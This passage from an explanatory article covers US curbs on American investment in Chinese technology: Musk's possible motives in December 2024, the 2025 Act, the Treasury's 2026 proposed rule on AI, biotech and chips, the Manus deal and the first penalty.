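Musk could easily have learned that the curbs were in the bill. Congress had argued about them for years. On 18 December, while Musk was posting, FDD Action (2024), an advocacy group that favours a hard line on China, publicly urged Congress to keep the curbs in the bill. Tesla also had lobbyists in Washington.

Their disclosures do not show an interest in the subject, however. The U.S. Senate's *Lobbying Report* (2024), which Tesla signed in July 2024, lists dozens of issues, from tariffs to AM radio in cars, but not outbound investment. The U.S. Senate's *Lobbying Report* (2025), from April 2025, does not list it either. This is weak evidence, because both forms include "Artificial Intelligence" and "General trade policies", which could cover almost anything, and neither form deals with the last three months of 2024.

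Musk's posts suggest, if anything, that he did not know about the curbs. He misstated what the bill did about the Washington football stadium, so he had probably not studied its 1,547 pages. He must have known about the curbs by the time he answered DeLauro, but the first bill had already been abandoned.

### Whether his interests were the reason

Musk's stake in Tesla was so large that even a small expected loss from the curbs would have given him a reason to oppose them. A 1 percent fall in the company's value would have cost him more than $1 billion.

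Kuttner inferred Musk's motive partly from his reaction to the final bill. Musk praised it for shrinking total spending, although the budget figures in the first and last versions were almost identical. Kuttner reasoned that if spending was not the real issue, the curbs must have been. He was right that the money hardly changed, since the final bill kept the disaster and farm aid. But Musk had complained about other things too. The Hill's *Democrat accuses Musk of tanking spending bill over China restrictions* listed the bill's length and the pay rise for Congress among his main objections. The final bill was less than a tenth as long and had no pay rise, so Musk could honestly have thought he had won.

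Musk said nothing about the curbs, as the columnist Josh Rogin pointed out in The Washington Post. His silence is weak evidence that he was not trying to block them. The curbs were new regulation of business, so he could have denounced them on those grounds without mentioning Tesla, but he would also have had good reason to keep quiet if he wanted to protect his Chinese business. He could have demanded a clean bill whether he had the curbs in mind or had never heard of them.

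Musk's later conduct gives the theory little support. ProMarket judged that, at least from the outside, he did not seem to have "dabbled much" in China policy during Trump's second term. If protecting Tesla in China had been worth bringing down a funding bill, one might expect him to have kept trying to influence China policy once he worked for the government, though he may have done so privately or found that Trump would not listen. Trump later signed a revised version of the curbs.

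Musk had a conflict of interest in December 2024. He had a large stake in Tesla, which depended on the Chinese government, and he used his influence, which came partly from his role under Trump, to oppose a bill that regulated American investment in China. The conflict was narrower than his accusers claimed, because the curbs threatened only a small part of what Tesla might do in China. If he did not know the curbs were in the bill, they cannot have swayed him, and no one has proved that he knew or what his motive was.

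Trump later treated Musk's business in China as a problem. In March 2025, after reports that the Pentagon would brief Musk on plans for a possible war with China, Trump said that such plans should not be shown to a businessman. Fortune (2025) quoted him as saying, "Elon has businesses in China, and he would be susceptible perhaps to that."

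## How the curbs became law in 2025 and what the Treasury proposed in 2026

Andy Barr and John Moolenaar proposed the curbs again in H.R. 10559 on 24 December 2024, three days after Biden signed the third bill without the curbs. Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, chaired the House committee on competition with China. H.R. 10559 had almost no chance of passing because that Congress ended ten days later and all unfinished bills lapsed, and the curbs took another year to become law.

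### The route to the defence law

Trump kept the Treasury programme in January 2025, although he could have ended it by revoking Biden's executive order. In a February memorandum, the America First Investment Policy, he ordered a review of whether Biden's restrictions were strict enough and said his administration was considering limits on more sectors, including biotechnology and hypersonics.

Congress left the curbs out of its next funding bill, in March 2025. That spring Barr, Cornyn and others sponsored a new version, the Foreign Investment Guardrails to Help Thwart (FIGHT) China Act. In September Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington State, reportedly blocked the measure. Senate leaders often add measures to the defence bill as a package that needs every senator's consent, so one objection can hold up a measure that most senators support.

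Negotiators put a revised version of the curbs, the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act of 2025 (the 2025 Act), into the final defence bill for fiscal year 2026. Trump signed the bill on 18 December 2025, a year to the day after he came out against the first funding bill. *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls*, from the research firm Rhodium Group, credits Moolenaar's committee with getting the 2025 Act started.

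The Act gave the Treasury programme a statutory basis but did not immediately change the rules for investors, as HSF Kramer explained. The changes depend on new regulations, which the Treasury has until March 2027 to issue.

### How the 2025 Act differs from the 2024 provision

| | 2024 provision | 2025 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | China, including Hong Kong and Macau | China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro |
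| Technical limits | Written into the bill, though the Treasury could adjust them | Set by the Treasury |
| Adding technologies | Treasury could add them only to the reporting list | Treasury can also add them to the prohibited list |
| Deadline for new rules | 450 days after signature | 450 days after signature |
| Money authorised | $150 million for each of the first two fiscal years | $150 million for each of fiscal years 2026 and 2027 |
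| Sanctions powers | Yes | Yes |

The longer list of countries matters less than it appears to, because American sanctions already forbid most investment in Iran, North Korea and Cuba and heavily restrict it in Russia. The law firm Dechert's *National Security Regulation & Investment Risk* also said that parts of the expansion may overlap with existing restrictions.

The Treasury's power to decide which technologies are covered changed more. The 2024 bill set the compute thresholds and chip sizes. The 2025 Act names five sectors (semiconductors, AI, quantum technology, supercomputing and hypersonics) and lets the Treasury Secretary set the technical limits in each. According to *Treasury Proposes Rule to Implement COINS Act Outbound Investment Curbs* (2026), which restates the department's announcement, the Secretary can also add technologies that Congress did not name, after consulting congressional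 committees and taking public comment.

Thresholds written into a statute are hard to update, and AI has changed quickly since 2024, so there was a good case for letting the Treasury set them. But the law's reach now depends heavily on who runs the Treasury. Under the same Act, a Secretary who wants better relations with Beijing could set loose limits, while a stricter one could ban whole industries.

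The money was for the Treasury to build up the programme and hire staff, according to *Congress Passes Expanded Outbound Investment Controls and Broader Sanctions Authorities*, a briefing by the law firm Seward & Kissel. As in 2024, Congress only authorised the sum and would have to appropriate it separately.

### The proposed ban on AI investment

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent published the proposed rule on 22 October 2026, about ten months after Trump signed the Act. It would replace the existing regulations, though they would still govern deals made while they were in force. The public has until 7 December to comment, and the final rule is due by 13 March 2027.

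The largest change is to the AI rules. The existing rule sorts Chinese AI developers by their systems' purpose and training compute. The proposal drops those tests and bars Americans from investing in a covered company that develops any AI system. It also renames AI systems "super intelligence systems", or SI systems, after Trump's preferred term. The name is misleading because the definition doesn't require superhuman ability. Rhodium Group reads the definition as covering anything that runs on a model, such as agent software, industrial robots, drones and self-driving cars.

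The start-up in the earlier example trained a model on ordinary text with 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Today an American fund can buy a stake in it and report the purchase within 30 days. The proposal would ban that purchase, even if the start-up had used only a thousandth as much compute.

Rhodium Group attributes the change to the pace of the technology, which has made it hard to identify advanced models by any single number. Training compute was always a rough measure. A small model can be dangerous if its makers built it for a weapon, and developers keep getting more ability out of the same amount of computing. A flat ban avoids that problem, and investors don't have to find out how a company trained its models. But it also covers Chinese firms whose software schedules deliveries or sorts photographs, and the security argument for banning investment in them is much weaker. The Treasury could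 have lowered the thresholds or kept a reporting tier for harmless uses, but it proposed neither.

The new definition would also settle whether the rules cover software for self-driving cars. The existing rule leaves this open because it does not define "control of robotic systems".

If an American carmaker such as Tesla set up its own software subsidiary in China, the answer would then depend on the exception for dealings between a parent and its subsidiary. If the final rule keeps the existing protection for work already under way, older software projects would probably be safe, but a new project to develop driving software in China could be forbidden. Today, such a project might only have to be reported, or might not be covered by the rule at all.

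### Biotechnology, chips and Chinese control

Biotechnology was not among the five sectors Congress named. On 21 May 2026 the House China committee wrote to the Treasury, urging it to add biotechnology as a prohibited sector. Dechert says the letter focused on licensing deals between American and Chinese drug companies. Rhodium Group had expected the Treasury to start by requiring reports, and at most to ban a few niches with clear military uses.

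Instead, the proposal would ban investment across much of the biotechnology industry. WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026) lists the categories, some of which have an obvious link to weapons, such as engineering organisms to make restricted toxins or explosives. Others are ordinary commercial products, including vaccines, antibodies, small-molecule drugs and biofuels. The list also covers brain-computer interfaces and biological manufacturing equipment. Most entries have no technical limit, so a company making a routine medicine by biological methods could fall under the same ban as one working on a novel toxin.

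The chip rules would grow in both tiers, by Rhodium Group's account. The Treasury would ban investment in Chinese companies that make:

- high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI chips depend on
- chips hardened against radiation, which satellites need
- inputs for deep-ultraviolet lithography, an older but still important way of printing chips
- optical parts that carry data between the machines in an AI data centre.

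Investors would have to report stakes in companies that make any other chips, only test and package them, or build equipment for older kinds of chip.

The proposal would ban some investments that now only have to be reported. The existing rule already bans them when the Chinese company is on certain blacklists. The Treasury would add the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies (the 1260H list) and a forthcoming list of biotechnology companies. According to Rhodium Group, the ban would apply even if only an affiliate or subsidiary of the target were on one of the lists. This would mainly affect chip investments, because the proposal leaves no category of AI investments that only have to be reported.

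The definition of a Chinese company would widen too. A business registered elsewhere would be covered if a Chinese company, government body, citizen or permanent resident could direct its management through shares, a contract or other means. The Treasury would also look at where a company does most of its work, regardless of where it is formally headquartered. Rhodium Group expects this to cover many Chinese biotechnology firms registered in the Cayman Islands.

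American executives at foreign companies currently may not direct prohibited deals. The proposal would also require them to notify the Treasury personally of any reportable deal they knowingly direct.

The Treasury's proposed rule would apply only to investments of more than $50,000 and would exclude many financial investments, including stock purchases, according to *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (Wiseman and Tang, 2026), an Associated Press report.

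### Reactions in Washington and Beijing

The first American responses came mostly from lawyers and policy analysts. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank, told the Associated Press that the rule shows markets that Washington is tracking where American capital goes and what it helps build. Jason Chipman, a partner at WilmerHale, said it would require "more substantial compliance programs". Ryan Majerus, a former trade official now at the law firm King & Spalding, called it the first step in a fairly long process and expected stricter enforcement to follow.

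China's Ministry of Commerce said on 24 October that it strongly opposed the curbs and reserved the right to take "corresponding measures", according to People's Daily's *Proposed US investment curbs slammed* (2026). The state-run newspaper also cited business leaders who said the curbs would benefit neither side and would not make China less attractive to investors.

Industry has long objected that foreign rivals would take the business Americans gave up. That objection is stronger for biotechnology than for most of the original sectors, because American drug companies look to Chinese laboratories for new medicines. If the Treasury stops them from investing in those laboratories while European companies remain free to do so, the work will continue and the Europeans will benefit. Rhodium Group says the Treasury shares this concern. The firm expects the administration to use its trade deals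 to press trading partners to adopt similar rules.

### Manus and the limits of the existing rule

The best-known test of the Treasury programme came within months of its start. In spring 2025 the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders that makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as research or booking travel. The Treasury began to review the deal. China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) reports that Manus then closed its Chinese offices, laid off staff and moved to Singapore, where its parent company reincorporated. It describes the move as a way round the American restrictions. Rhodium Group says the Treasury struggled to justify its review after the move.

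Despite Manus's move to Singapore, the Treasury could have argued that it was still a Chinese company when Benchmark invested, because it still had its Chinese offices. But the existing rule also depends on what kind of AI a company develops. Manus had built its agent largely on models that other companies had trained, including Anthropic's Claude, and such an agent does not easily meet a test based on training compute.

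The 2024 provision would not have helped with this deal even if Congress had passed it, because its regulations would not have been due until March 2026, almost a year after Benchmark invested. Its text was also not clearly better suited to such a case. Its ownership test did not count shares held by ordinary Chinese citizens, such as a start-up's founders, though its chip test might have covered Manus if the company had trained its own models on the most powerful chips.

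The 2026 proposal would close both gaps. Agent software would count as an SI system regardless of who trained the underlying model, and a company in Singapore would be covered if Chinese citizens could direct its management. Once the rule took effect, a fund would probably have to forgo an investment like Benchmark's.

China's main planning agency ordered Meta, the owner of Facebook, to undo its purchase of Manus, which it had bought for more than $2 billion. By June 2026, early investors, including the Chinese technology company Tencent, were planning to buy Manus back for about $2 billion (The Business Times, *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta*, 2026). A month later, Tencent was in talks to become the largest shareholder (Li, *Tencent seeks control of Manus*, 2026). China's government did not want American buyers to have the technology, while the Treasury had worried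 about American money helping to develop it.

### The first penalty

The Treasury's first penalty concerned a far smaller deal. On 19 April 2025, a Chinese fund controlled by Amidi, the American parent of Plug and Play Tech Center, invested about $92,478 in Noematrix, a private Shanghai company that develops AI for robots. The rule allowed the investment but required Amidi to report it, and Amidi did not. The Treasury found the deal through its own monitoring and fined Amidi $200,000, according to *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000* (2026), which restates the department's announcement. The department imposed the fine in July 2026 and announced it on 7 October, according to Simpson Thacher's *Treasury Announces First Enforcement Penalty*.

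The fine was more than twice the investment. The rule allows this for small deals because its maximum penalty is never below $250,000. The Treasury enforced the reporting duty against a company that had broken no ban, and did so through a subsidiary in China.

The US Treasury received only about 100 notifications in the programme's first 21 months, or fewer than five a month, according to its proposed rule, *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). They came from venture capital firms, asset managers, banks and individuals. This partly answers the question the Congressional Research Service raised in 2024 about how much the government could learn from investors. The count excludes deals that investors abandoned because of the rule and deals they failed to report, such as Amidi's.

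### What the delay cost

If Biden had signed the 2024 provision on 21 December 2024, its regulations would have been due by 16 March 2026. The rules under the 2025 Act are due by 13 March 2027, 362 days later. The actual gap could have been different, because the Treasury might finish rules before or after a deadline.

The Treasury programme restricted American investment throughout those 362 days, so the only loss was what the 2024 provision would have added to those restrictions.

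For AI, that was mainly the chip test. At the rate of the first 21 months, investors would report about 57 AI and chip deals in 362 days. The chip test could have affected only the AI deals in which the Chinese company used the most powerful chips, so a few dozen is a generous estimate of the reported investments that the Treasury could have stopped if it had had the power. The estimate leaves out unreported deals, and a single investment in an important company could matter more than all the others.

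The Treasury programme also left out hypersonics, although American venture capital seems unlikely to go to Chinese missile makers. The loss of the securities provisions may have mattered more. The December 2024 draft would have required Americans to give up shares in listed Chinese military-industrial companies after a year. A 2021 order already barred them from buying such shares but did not force existing owners to sell.

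Despite these losses, Congress granted a wider power in 2025 than the one it dropped in 2024. The 2024 provision would not have let the Treasury ban investment in biotechnology, so Trump would have had to try an executive order, which a successor could revoke. If the Treasury adopts its proposal largely unchanged, the curbs will arrive about a year late and cover far more of the Chinese economy than those Congress dropped.
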